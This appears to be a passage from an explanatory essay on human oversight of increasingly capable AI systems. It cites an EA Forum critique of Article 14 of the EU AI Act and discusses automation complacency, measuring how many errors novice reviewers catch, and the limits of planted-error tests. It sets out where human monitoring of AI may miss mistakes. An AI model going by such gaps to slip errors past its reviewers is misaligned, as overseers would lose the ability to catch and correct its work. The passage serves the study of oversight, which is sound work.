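All of these tests assume that someone can recognize a failure, which may stop being true as AI systems improve. *The EU AI Act looks to implement human oversight*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that the more capable a system is, the harder it will be to supervise. It cites psychological research suggesting that people come to trust accurate systems, and that people who trust automation more are less likely to notice when it fails. The post criticizes Article 14 of the Act for not seriously addressing this.

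A better system can still be safer overall. The improved car in the example is safer than the old one as long as drivers catch more than 90% of the hazards that remain. But a driver who stops paying attention could still see a truck by looking up, while someone asked to judge a proof or a large program they can't follow will miss errors however hard they try, so better warnings won't help them.

Developers can measure part of this problem by having novices judge work that experts can check. Suppose novices review 100 answers, 20 of which are wrong, and approve 14 of the wrong ones. They have caught 30% of the errors, and developers can test whether more time or an AI assistant raises that rate. If developers expect an improvement to carry over to work that even experts can't check, they are making another assumption about people, which they can't test directly because there is no answer key.

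Testers who plant errors in otherwise sound work know what a judge should find, even when the task is difficult. But they can only plant kinds of errors they understand, so a judge who finds all of them may still miss the mistakes that a more capable system makes on its own.
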